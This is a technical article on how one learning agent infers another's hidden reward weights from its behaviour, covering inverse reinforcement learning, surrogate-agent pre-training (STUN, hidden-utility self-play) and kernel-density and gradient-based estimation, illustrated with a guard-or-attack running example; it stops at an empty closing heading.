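# Inferring the Hidden Reward Style of Other Learning Agents from Their Behaviour

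## What an observer sees and what it tries to infer

Reward inference between agents means using a record of another agent's behaviour to work out what it is rewarded for. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot, a driver or an animal. Most methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The designers of an artificial agent know its reward because they wrote it, but other agents that share a road or a game with it generally have to act without knowing it.

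A driver joining a motorway has to guess whether the car behind a gap will brake or close the gap, which depends on how much that car's driver cares about safety and speed. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, suggest learning these preferences from recordings of earlier merges. The agent that watches is called the observer, and the agent whose reward it doesn't know is called the observed agent.

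Agents can sometimes cooperate without inferring each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed A. and Jose, 2026), each agent learned a model of its own reward and applied it to what happened to the others. The agents learned to cooperate in all three test environments. However, an observer that judges everyone by its own reward cannot tell how their priorities differ from its own, so a cautious agent would misjudge a teammate that is rewarded for fighting.

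### States, actions, policies and games

The usual mathematical model of a single agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, each describing everything that matters for what happens next, a set of actions a, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function R(s,a). A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards.

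With several agents, the description becomes a Markov game. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which every player has its own actions and reward function, and both the next state and each player's reward can depend on what all the players do. A policy can therefore be best only relative to the other players' policies. The policy that earns the most against a given set of them is called a best response. If the others hold their policies fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process for the remaining player, with the others' behaviour averaged into the transitions and rewards. Many methods rely on this reduction to apply single-agent techniques to games.

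What the observer can see varies. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer sees the other agents' observations and actions, and lacks only their reward. This assumption is generous, because an observer may have to infer the actions too. In robot soccer, for example, a player sees the ball and the other robots move and has to work out from this that a pass took place.

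### The hidden reward as a weighted sum

If a reward could be any function at all, an observer would have little hope of pinning it down from a few minutes of play. A common simplification is to assume that the observer knows the list of things the other agent might care about, and does not know how much each one counts:

R_B(s,a) = B · R(s,a) = B₁R₁(s,a) + B₂R₂(s,a) + … + B_kR_k(s,a)

R₁ to R_k are the reward components, for example safety, speed or damage dealt. The numbers in B are the reward weights, which the observer tries to estimate. Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such a set of weights an agent's "character", and give the example of drivers who put safety first and others who put speed first.

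Two agents with the same abilities, in the same environment, will behave differently if their weights differ, because the weights determine which policy scores highest. Suppose one way of playing yields 10 units of safety and 2 of damage over a match, and another yields 4 of safety and 9 of damage. An agent with weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on damage scores them at 8.4 and 5.0, so it plays the first way. If the weights are swapped, the scores become 3.6 and 8.0, so it plays the second way. A reward style is the pattern of behaviour that goes with a set of weights.

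Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built styles of this kind into the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II used as a research test. The standard version rewards only winning, which gives agents little reason to differ. They replaced that reward with a conservative component, the health of surviving friendly units, and an aggressive one, the total damage to the enemy, so that different weights produce anything from careful to reckless play. In a second environment, where prey flee from predators, the components include keeping away from predators and saving energy. No choice of B in the linear form can describe an agent whose reward depends on something missing from the list. They therefore also tested non-linear mixtures, in which B holds the parameters of a small neural network.

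### A running example

A small case will do for most of the ideas that follow. A teammate repeatedly chooses between two actions. Guard yields 1 unit of safety and no damage. Attack yields 1 unit of damage and no safety. The teammate's reward is

(1 − b) · safety + b · damage

so that Guard is worth 1 − b to it and Attack is worth b. The observer knows everything except b.

If the teammate always took the better action, the observer would learn only whether b lies above or below one half. Real agents are less consistent, and a standard way to describe this is to call them Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(λ × value of the action). The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly value governs choice. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. For the teammate this gives

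P(Attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2b − 1)))

and with λ = 2 the results are as follows.

| b | Value of Guard | Value of Attack | Probability of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

Because of this inconsistency, the frequency of attacks carries information about the size of b, but a single action is weak evidence. A teammate with b = 0.8 is about 3.3 times as likely to attack as one with b = 0.2, and the cautious teammate still attacks nearly a quarter of the time. The observer also needs some idea of λ, because λ affects how often a teammate attacks. At λ = 10, the teammate with b = 0.8 would attack more than 99% of the time.

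### Next action, policy or reward

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that predicts a property of interest from part of the interaction history. The simplest property to predict is the agent's next action. For example, the observer can count how often the teammate has attacked and use that frequency as the probability that it will attack next.

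A policy is a larger target because it covers every situation. The observer can fit one to recorded pairs of situations and actions, which is called behavioural cloning, but the number of situations makes this difficult. If the choice depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, a frequency table needs up to mⁿ entries, and the observer will never have the data to fill most of them. More compact models, such as decision trees or neural networks, need less storage, but they still have to extrapolate from surface similarity in situations the observer has not seen.

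An observer can instead estimate the reward. It assumes that the agent is pursuing something, looks for the reward weights that would make its behaviour sensible, and predicts what an agent with those weights would do. Suppose the enemy puts on armour that cuts the damage from Attack to a quarter. An observer that has copied the policy of a teammate with b = 0.8 still expects attacks 77% of the time. An observer that has inferred b can work out that Attack is now worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as Guard, and so expects attacks half the time, even before it has seen the teammate fight an armoured enemy.

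The observer can also use a reward estimate to infer what would help or hinder the teammate, whereas a copied policy only shows how to act in the teammate's place.

This advantage holds only if the observer knows how the new situation changes the components and the estimate does not depend on features specific to the old situation. In games, these features are most likely to be the other players. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned naively tend to produce undesirable behaviour in games with different players from those in the original data. In *MA-UITD*, a method for inferring the rewards of interacting animals and artificial agents, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the underlying difficulty to the fact that choices reflect both an agent's preferences and its expectations about others.

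In the running example, ignoring the teammate's expectations leads the observer to misjudge b. Suppose Attack does damage only when the observer also attacks, and the teammate expects the observer to attack a quarter of the time. With b = 0.8, the teammate will attack in half of the rounds. An observer that ignores the teammate's expectations will conclude that b is 0.5, and will underestimate how often the same teammate attacks when paired with a partner it trusts to join in, which is 77% of the time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues deal with this by first averaging the consequences of each action over what the agent believes the others will do, and then applying the agent's preference weights.

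### Two meanings of "learning agent"

The phrase "learning agent" covers two situations that call for different methods. In one, the agent learned its policy through reinforcement learning but finished learning before the observer began watching. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) explicitly assumes that the observed agent's policy does not change over time and that the agent does not take actions merely to explore. The policy need not be perfect, and in the paper's experiments one of the observed agents had stopped learning somewhat short of the best policy.

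In the other situation, the agent is still changing its policy while the observer watches. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that an observer may not be able to wait for the learning to finish, because it has to cooperate or compete with the learner in the meantime. Methods for fixed policies can mislead here. A teammate with b = 0.8 that has just started to learn may attack half the time because it has not yet discovered that attacking is rewarding, and a method that treats this as settled behaviour will estimate b as 0.5.

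However, the learning process also carries information. If the share of attacks rises from 50% towards 77%, the rise suggests a high b. A learner also gets into situations that an expert avoids. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, whose mistakes and corrections show which states are dangerous. To use such evidence, the observer must assume something about how the agent learns. Ramponi and colleagues assume that the agent adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers, among others, no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero.

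An agent whose reward weights themselves change over time is a further complication, and it can arise whether or not the agent is learning.

### Where the methods come from

Research on modelling other agents is older than reinforcement learning. Albrecht and Stone trace it to fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player assumes that the others will keep choosing actions with the frequencies they have shown so far. Between 1993 and 1996, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch assumed that an opponent in games such as checkers judged positions by a hidden weighted sum of board features, and they searched for the weights that best explained its moves.

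Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that is presumably pursuing it, developed separately. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with three algorithms, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They also pointed out that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a difficulty the field has faced ever since.

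Ramachandran and Amir responded in 2007 with a method that assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior, the probabilities before any observation, and multiplies each by how likely a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward would be to act as observed. The result is a posterior, which shows how plausible each reward remains. They named modelling opponents in competitive games, including poker, as one use for the method.

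In 2010 Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues extended the idea to several agents at once in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated four traffic signals, two of which had different priorities because they were near a highway, and learned a reward for each from about 15,000 recorded decisions per signal. A central controller then maximised a weighted sum of the four rewards, and it managed traffic better than the hand-written rules it had learned from. The weights in that sum set how much each agent counts, whereas reward weights in the sense of B describe how much an agent cares about each component. The study solved for each signal separately, because the four together have some 43 million joint states, and it did not model how the agents reason about each other.

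### From watching to responding

Recent work joins the two traditions in a fixed order of steps, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set out most plainly:

1. Before meeting anyone, sample many possible sets of reward weights and train surrogate agents on them, to stand in for the unknown agents that will come later. Alongside these surrogates, train a reward-conditioned policy for the observer, that is, a single policy that takes the weights as an extra input and behaves accordingly.
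2. On meeting an unknown agent, record its trajectories.
3. Compare the trajectories with the surrogates' behaviour to estimate the weights.
4. Feed the estimate into the reward-conditioned policy and act on the result, without further training.

In the running example, the observer would practise with teammates at many values of b, watch the new teammate for a few rounds, and estimate its b at, say, 0.7. It would then play as it had learned to play with such a teammate. Lee and Kwon follow the same order but use one trained policy for almost every step. They search for the weights that make the observed actions most probable under that policy, run it with those weights to predict the other agents' next actions, and have the observer choose its own action for the predicted situation.

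## Training surrogate agents with sampled rewards

To infer a teammate's reward weights, an observer has to know how agents with different weights behave. In the running example, a formula shows that a teammate with b = 0.8 attacks 77% of the time. No such formula exists for a StarCraft battle, and the observer can't learn the relationship from recordings of real agents, because they contain observations and actions but not the reward behind them. Designers therefore train surrogate agents with rewards they have chosen, record their behaviour, and label each recording with the reward weights that produced it.

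An estimator can learn from the surrogates' labelled recordings which behaviour goes with which weights, and the observer can practise alongside the surrogates. The labels have to be right for estimation, because the estimate will be wrong if surrogates with b = 0.8 play differently from real teammates with b = 0.8. They don't have to be right for practice, as long as some surrogate plays as the real teammate does.

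### Joint pre-training in STUN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues put surrogates to both uses in their framework, which they call STUN, for Synergistic Teaming with UNknown agents. Pre-training runs as follows:

1. The designers choose the reward components and the way B combines them, either as a weighted sum or through a small neural network.
2. They draw a value of B at random.
3. They train surrogates and the observer's own agents together, with both sides earning the reward R_B. The observer's policy receives B as an extra input.
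4. They store the surrogates' behaviour as triples (o, a, R): an observation, the action that followed, and the reward function that produced it.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for many values of B. Suppose the draw in the running example is b = 0.8. The surrogate and the observer both receive a reward of 0.2 per unit of safety and 0.8 per unit of damage, so the observer can learn that attacking brings reward. If the next draw is b = 0.2, the same policy has to learn to protect its partner when its input is 0.2.

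Training maximises the expected value of the starting state under the sampled reward, written J_{π,B}(θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy network. The parameters move along the gradient

∇_θ J_{π,B}(θ) = E[ Q_B(s,a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | o, B) ]

where E averages over the situations and actions that the current policy produces. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a | o, B) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely, given the observation o and the weights B. Multiplying it by Q_B(s,a), the action's value under the sampled reward, gives the better actions the stronger push. B therefore appears twice. In Q_B it settles which actions count as good, and as an input to π it lets the policy behave differently for different partners. Without B as an input, the updates for b = 0.2 and b = 0.8 would pull the same parameters in opposite directions, and the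 policy would end up as a compromise.

During pre-training, the value Q_B can use the full state and every agent's action. The policy uses only o and B, so each agent can later act on its own observations.

The triples could also come from recordings of known agents whose reward the observer can see. *Collaborative AI Teaming in Unknown Environments via Active Goal Deduction* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also uses the labels to train a small network that corrects the estimator's error. The designers know each surrogate's true B, so they can run the estimator on surrogates and measure how far the resulting reward differs from the true one.

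The choice of components limits the styles that surrogates can show. In the predator-prey environment, predators chase the nearest prey, and half of the prey are unknown agents while the observer controls the other half. The reward has four kinds of component:

- greed, which penalises prey for staying close together and so pushes them to spread out and explore
- safety, which favours evading the predators
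- movement cost, which charges for the energy that moving uses
- preference, which gives particular predator-prey pairs more or less weight, so that one predator can matter more to an agent than another.

The researchers combined these into rewards with two to six dimensions. Their StarCraft surrogates differ only in how conservatively or aggressively they play.

### One policy for every character

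Lee and Kwon replace the population of surrogates with one network, which they call a multi-character policy. Its inputs are what the agent observes and a vector c of reward weights, the agent's character. In their main experiment, 21 simulated vehicles share a highway and c weights three reward terms. The training loop is short:

1. At the start of each episode, reset the road and draw a character c at random.
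2. At each time step, feed the observation and c to the policy network. It returns an acceleration and a second continuous number, which a rounding rule turns into a discrete lane-change decision.
3. Carry out the action, and collect the reward for character c and the next observation.
4. Update the policy network and a second network, the critic, which estimates the value Q(o,a;c) of an action for an agent of that character.

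The critic learns to match the reward just received plus its own estimate of the next step's value. The policy network's loss is −Q, so each update moves it towards actions to which the critic assigns a higher value for the current c. Over many episodes, the policy network is trained on characters from across the whole range and can interpolate between them.

In STUN, the extra input B describes the agents that the observer wants to help. Here, c describes the agent that is acting, so the same network can drive the observer's car and predict what other drivers will do. It also gives the probability of any action for any character, so the estimator needs no stored triples. Lee and Kwon trained this policy once, but trained the comparison algorithms separately for each of five levels of traffic diversity.

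The drawback is that the observer models every other driver as itself with different reward weights, so it cannot represent a driver who cares about the same things but learned to drive in another way.

### Practice partners with hidden preferences

Another line of work uses surrogates only as practice partners. It began with a weakness of self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Agents that assume a partner like themselves can settle on ways of coordinating that people don't follow or fit into. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soups.

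A common remedy, fictitious co-play, trains a pool of self-play agents, keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each, and then trains a new agent with all of them as partners. However, every agent in the pool still pursues the game's official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion soup and tomato soup both earn 20 points, but tomatoes take more walking, so every agent in the pool cooks onions. When the final agent meets a partner who prefers tomatoes, it puts onions in the partner's pot, and the mixed soup earns nothing.

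Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a reward of its own. One player pursues the game's score, while the other pursues a hidden reward that only it can see. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could earn more of its own reward by changing policy alone. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy, meaning one that doesn't adapt to its partner, is part of such an equilibrium for some hidden reward. The proof allows any function of states and actions as the reward, so it gives no guarantee for the much smaller set of rewards that they use in practice:

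R_w = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ records which events have just happened, such as picking up an onion, placing a tomato in a pot or delivering a soup, and w gives each event a weight. The designers draw each weight from a short list, often −10, 0 and 10. Depending on their weights, some partners will seek out onions and others will avoid delivering soup.

Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so a random draw produces near-duplicates. Yu and colleagues filter them by what the partners do. For each partner i they estimate EC_k(i), the expected number of times event k happens in a game, and score a set S of partners by

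ED(S) = Σ_{i,j in S} Σ_k c_k · |EC_k(i) − EC_k(j)|

where c_k is one divided by the largest expected count of event k, so that frequent events don't swamp rare ones. They start with one partner at random, then keep adding whichever remaining partner raises the score most. In this way they cut 36 biased partners down to 18. They add 18 partners that pursue the official score, namely three training stages of six agents, and then train the final agent with partners drawn at random from all 36.

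The final agent also pursues the official score. It helps a partner cook tomato soup because finished tomato soups earn points, whereas a STUN agent would help because its partner values tomatoes. The final agent does not explicitly estimate w either, and relies on a network with memory to pick up the partner's habits during the game.

Filtering the partners matters more than having a larger pool. When the researchers put the 18 rejected partners back, the score with models of human players fell from 107 to 84 in one kitchen and from 160 to 139 in another, but held steady in a third. The gain was largest with scripted partners that had strong habits. In Distant Tomato, with a partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, the final agent averaged 278 points, compared with 23 for the best of three comparison methods.

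Results with human players were more mixed. Sixty volunteers, most of them new to the game, were split evenly between five kitchens. They first played freely with four agents and ranked them. Agents from hidden-utility self-play ranked highest in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where volunteers preferred another agent. Each volunteer then played 24 games, with instructions to score as highly as possible. The table gives average scores over both player positions.

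| Kitchen | Hidden-utility self-play | Best of the three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 330 |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 188 |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 136 |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 336 |
| Many Orders | 383 | 324 |

The gain in Counter Circuit is about one extra soup per game, and the gain in Many Orders is about three. In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the method's agent scored slightly lower on average than the others, although scores there varied widely from game to game. The agent did behave as intended, since it was the only one to add tomatoes to pots that already held some. But people who want a high score can also switch to onions, and then the agent's ability to cooperate on tomato soups helps little.

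### Choosing which rewards to sample

Hidden-utility self-play draws its reward weights at random and removes duplicates after training, which takes a lot of compute. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) compares ways of choosing the weights before training. Its partner agents all have the goal of delivering soups, but they were trained with different shaping rewards, the small extra rewards that designers add when the real objective is rewarded too rarely to learn from. The shaping rewards give a weight from 0 to 10 to each of six features, such as picking up a dish or standing near a pot.

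They chose ten sets of weights by each of four methods:

- uniform random draws
- a stratified grid, which divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and uses every part exactly once
- a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the game's code and 41 earlier sets of weights with their results
- a small network that learned from the same 41 examples to predict scores, and picked the most promising of 1,000 random sets.

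(The authors call the last of these a "surrogate network", but it predicts scores and does not play.) For each set of weights, they trained a varied population of agents and one agent that responds well to that whole population. The ten responders then vote on every action. The test partners learned with a different algorithm and randomly chosen shaping weights. Average scores on the real objective in three kitchens were as follows:

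| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responder, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten responders, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten responders, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten responders, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten responders, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
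| Ten responders, score predictor | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Voting alone raises the score a great deal, so the fair baseline is a committee of ten responders that all learned with the standard weights. The stratified grid and the score predictor improved on that baseline by between 62% and 119%. The low results for hidden-utility self-play are harder to interpret because it was a single agent compared with committees of ten.

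Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking. The random draws had the widest average spread but did worst of the four in two kitchens, apparently because some of the sets clumped together and some produced poor players. The score predictor did about as well as the grid, though it covered 63% of each weight's range on average and the grid covered 97%. Practice partners have to be competent as well as different, and a designer who samples B uniformly doesn't control either quality.

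### When real agents differ from the surrogates

A real agent may have weights outside the ranges that the designers sampled. Lee and Kwon tested this by leaving gaps in the training range. When the policy was trained on characters from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1, the estimator gave good estimates for characters of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. When training covered only 0.2 to 0.8, estimates for characters of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 were somewhat less accurate but still close. These results are encouraging for modest gaps in a known component.

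A component missing from the list is a worse problem. Suppose the teammate with b = 0.8 also dislikes using ammunition, and each attack reduces its reward by 0.3. Attack is now worth 0.5 to it and Guard 0.2, so with λ = 2 it attacks 65% of the time. An observer whose surrogates are rewarded only for safety and damage will conclude that b = 0.65. Its predictions will be accurate until ammunition becomes free and the teammate starts attacking 77% of the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable list of events takes knowledge of the domain. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) reuse partners with hidden event-based rewards as training data for a model that adapts during play. They argue that agents trained against a population often struggle to adapt to partners unlike those in it.

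The surrogates may also have learned differently from the real agent. Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that unknown agents maximise their hidden reward, but two training algorithms can reach policies of different quality from the same reward. In the running example, λ can stand for that difference. A real teammate with b = 0.6 and λ = 10 attacks 88% of the time. If the surrogates all behave as though λ = 2, only those with b = 1 attack that often, so the observer will infer a total preference for damage when the real one is mild. This matters less for practice, because the b = 1 surrogate still attacks at the right rate. Zhang and colleagues tested STUN with partners trained by five standard algorithms, and on one StarCraft map it had the best team score with partners from four of the five.

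The same algorithm and reward can produce more than one stable way of playing. Suppose again that Attack does damage only if both players attack, and that both have b = 0.8 and always take the better action. Attacking is worth 0.8 if the partner attacks and nothing if the partner guards, while guarding is worth 0.2 either way. Two players who are both attacking will therefore go on attacking, and two who are both guarding will go on guarding. If a surrogate happened to settle on guarding, an estimator trained on its behaviour would learn that a teammate with b = 0.8 guards.

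Training surrogates jointly with the observer's agents can make this worse, because the two sides adapt to each other. *ToMCAT* (2025), a study of agents that model their teammates, trained policies together for every pair of agent types. Agents that didn't know their teammate's type had to pick one of these policies at random, and they failed to coordinate. The study suggests collecting data from random pairings to capture more of the ways a team can behave. Training several surrogates for each B from different starting points would also capture more of this variety, but it would take more training.

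Covering the possible rewards takes a lot of training when the reward has many components. With five values per weight, two weights give 25 combinations and six give 15,625. Hidden-utility self-play picks each weight from a short list, which still allows 216 combinations in the simplest kitchens and 34,992 in Distant Tomato, of which Yu and colleagues trained 36. A policy that takes the weights as an input reduces the problem because it can interpolate between the values it has seen, and STUN's performance held up as the number of reward dimensions rose from two to six. Varied partners also make the final agent harder to train. With only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became unstable and in three kitchens broke down, so Yu and colleagues used 300. They count computation among the main limits of their method, and suggest using human data to learn which rewards are likely, so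 that designers can avoid training partners that behave unlike any real person.

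## Estimating reward weights from surrogate behaviour

An observer can estimate another agent's reward weights by working out how probable the agent's behaviour would be under each possible set of weights. In the running example, suppose the observer considers only three values of b (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) and initially thinks them equally likely. If it then sees the teammate attack four times and guard once, the probability of that record for a given b is P(Attack)⁴ × P(Guard). By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies this by the prior probability of that b, then divides by the sum of these products over all three values so that the results add up to one.

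| b | P(Attack) | Probability of the record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.081 | 0.71 |

The posterior mean is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.71, which matches the probability of b = 0.8 only by coincidence. After five actions, the observer can almost rule out a cautious teammate, but there is still a 27% chance that the teammate values safety and damage equally. After 40 attacks and 10 guards, the probability of b = 0.8 would be above 0.999.

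### Why exact inference is slow in large games

This calculation was quick because the value of each action is b or 1 − b. In a longer game, the value of an action depends on everything that follows it. In Ramachandran and Amir's standard Bayesian method, the likelihood of an action is proportional to exp(λQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the action's value under optimal play. Q* depends on the reward, so the observer has to solve the whole game again for each candidate reward.

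Solving a StarCraft battle means training a policy, so a posterior built from a thousand candidate rewards would take a thousand training runs, all after the observer has met the unknown agent. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) leaves the standard method out of its larger experiments because that method was too slow to run. It replaces Q* with recordings of agents whose rewards are known, and STUN uses this method with recordings of surrogates.

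### The kernel density method

The observer starts with the m triples (o_j, a_j, B_j) stored during surrogate training. The derivation formalises the idea that weights B are a good explanation of what the unknown agent has just done if surrogates with weights close to B often did something similar.

By the definition of conditional probability,

p(o,a | B) = p(o,a,B) / p(B)

A kernel density estimate approximates each of the two densities on the right. It places a small bump on every recorded example and averages the bumps, so that the density is high wherever there are many examples nearby:

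p̂(o,a,B) = (1/m) Σ_j K((o,a),(o_j,a_j)) · K_R(B,B_j)

p̂(B) = (1/m) Σ_l K_R(B,B_l)

The kernel K measures how similar two observation-action pairs are, and K_R measures how similar two sets of weights are. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives

p̂(o,a | B) = Σ_j w_j(B) · K((o,a),(o_j,a_j)), where w_j(B) = K_R(B,B_j) / Σ_l K_R(B,B_l)

The w_j add up to one, so this is a weighted average over the surrogate recordings, in which the surrogates closest to B count most. Zhang and colleagues use Gaussian kernels:

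K = exp(−d_s² / 2h) and K_R = exp(−d_r² / 2h′)

where d_s is the distance between two observation-action pairs and d_r the distance between two sets of weights. The bandwidths h and h′ set how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The formulas leave out constants that are the same for every B and so cancel in the posterior.

Finally, the observer multiplies over the n steps it has watched and includes the prior:

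p̂(B | record) ∝ p(B) · Π_i Σ_j w_j(B) · K((o_i,a_i),(o_j,a_j))

Q* no longer appears, so the observer can score any candidate B without further training. With one or two weights, the observer can score every point on a grid. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move efficiently through many dimensions.

### Choosing the bandwidth

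Suppose the observer has many recordings of surrogates at b = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which attack 23%, 50% and 77% of the time. The example has no observations to compare, and K can be 1 when two actions match and 0 when they differ. The estimated probability of an attack under a candidate b is then a weighted average of the three attack rates.

When h′ is very small, the estimate for each candidate uses only that candidate's surrogates, and the calculation reproduces the exact posterior. A larger h′ also includes surrogates from other candidates. At h′ = 0.1, the estimate for b = 0.8 gives surrogates at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 relative weights of 1, 0.64 and 0.17. The following table shows how h′ affects the posterior after four attacks and one guard.

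| h′ | Estimated P(Attack) at b = 0.8 | Posterior for 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.77 | 0.02, 0.27, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.03, 0.28, 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.12, 0.31, 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.52 |

At h′ = 1 the observer has learned almost nothing, because the surrogates seem to behave alike whatever their weights. Watching for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. If the observer considers every b from 0 to 1 with h′ = 0.1, a teammate with b = 0.65 will eventually look like one with b = 0.87, because the blurred attack rate at 0.87 matches the teammate's real one. So a bandwidth that is too wide pulls estimates towards the middle when there is little data and can push them towards the extremes when there is a lot.

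A bandwidth that is too narrow gives poor estimates between the sampled values. At h′ = 0.001, the estimate for b = 0.7 comes almost entirely from surrogates at 0.8, which gives an attack rate of 77% instead of the correct 69%. Mandyam and colleagues recommend the smallest bandwidth the data allow, and set it to the variance of the distances between the training examples. The distances between 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the bandwidth would be 0.02, which causes little error in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest tuning the bandwidths on the surrogate data, where the correct answers are known.

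### What the consistency result guarantees

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimated density converges to the true one as the number of triples grows, provided that the training rewards cover the whole range of possible rewards, the true densities are smooth, and the bandwidths shrink, but not too fast. If the observed record also grows without limit, the posterior puts almost all its weight on rewards that would produce the same behaviour as the true one, as long as the prior doesn't exclude them. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an observer can't use it to work out how many steps are enough.

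Zhang and colleagues apply the result to STUN and conclude that the inferred reward is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but this doesn't follow for a finite record. In the worked example, no candidate exceeds 0.8, so the posterior mean is always below 0.8 and is too low on average for a teammate with b = 0.8.

### Gradient ascent on the character vector

With their multi-character policy, Lee and Kwon can search directly for the character c that best explains the observed actions. They start from a random c and repeat two steps until it stops changing:

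1. Add up the log-probabilities of the observed actions, U(c) = Σ_t [ln π(acceleration_t | o_t; c) + ln π(lane change_t | o_t; c)].
2. Move c a small distance in the direction that increases U, that is, c ← c + α∇_c U(c), where α is the step size.

This resembles ordinary neural network training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and only its input c changes.

In the running example, the slope of the log-likelihood is 2λ(k − n·P(Attack)) for k attacks in n rounds. After four attacks in five rounds, starting from b = 0.5, the slope is 4 × (4 − 2.5) = 6. A step size of 0.05 raises b to 0.80. At that value, the predicted number of attacks is 3.84, close to the observed 4, so the next step raises b only to 0.83. Eventually b converges to about 0.85, where the predicted attack rate equals the observed rate of 80%.

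For the driving policy, Lee and Kwon model the acceleration as Gaussian around the network's output, so a character scores well if the network, given that character, produces accelerations close to the real ones. If the network gets a lane change wrong, it adds a penalty based on the distance between its unrounded output and the actual change.

The search reached the true weights from a variety of starting points, with one exception. Estimates of the weight on keeping a safe distance from the following vehicle became inaccurate at 1.2 and above, probably because this reward term only penalises gaps that are too small. Once a driver nearly always leaves enough room, a higher weight hardly changes its behaviour.

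### How long the observer has to watch

With a record of 1,000 steps, the error in Lee and Kwon's estimated weights fell to almost zero after about 500 iterations. With longer records, the search took fewer iterations to come within 0.0005 of the true weights. This is useful for planning computation, but it doesn't show how large the error would be from a record of, say, 20 steps. The stopping rule also uses the true weights, which a real observer doesn't have.

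In the running example, for a teammate with b near 0.8 and λ = 2, the typical error of the gradient-ascent estimate after n rounds should be roughly 0.59/√n. That is about 0.27 after 5 rounds (although the formula is crude for so few), 0.08 after 50 and 0.02 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and reaching 0.0005 would take about 1.4 million.

Lee and Kwon's observer does far better because a continuous acceleration gives more information than a choice between two actions. The other drivers also appear to use the same policy network that the observer uses to explain them, and to act with little randomness. An observer would probably be less precise with drivers trained in some other way.

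If the agent's reward may change, the early part of a long record may describe weights the agent no longer has, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using only the latest n observations. A smaller n lets the estimate follow changes more quickly but makes it noisier.

### Comparing the two methods

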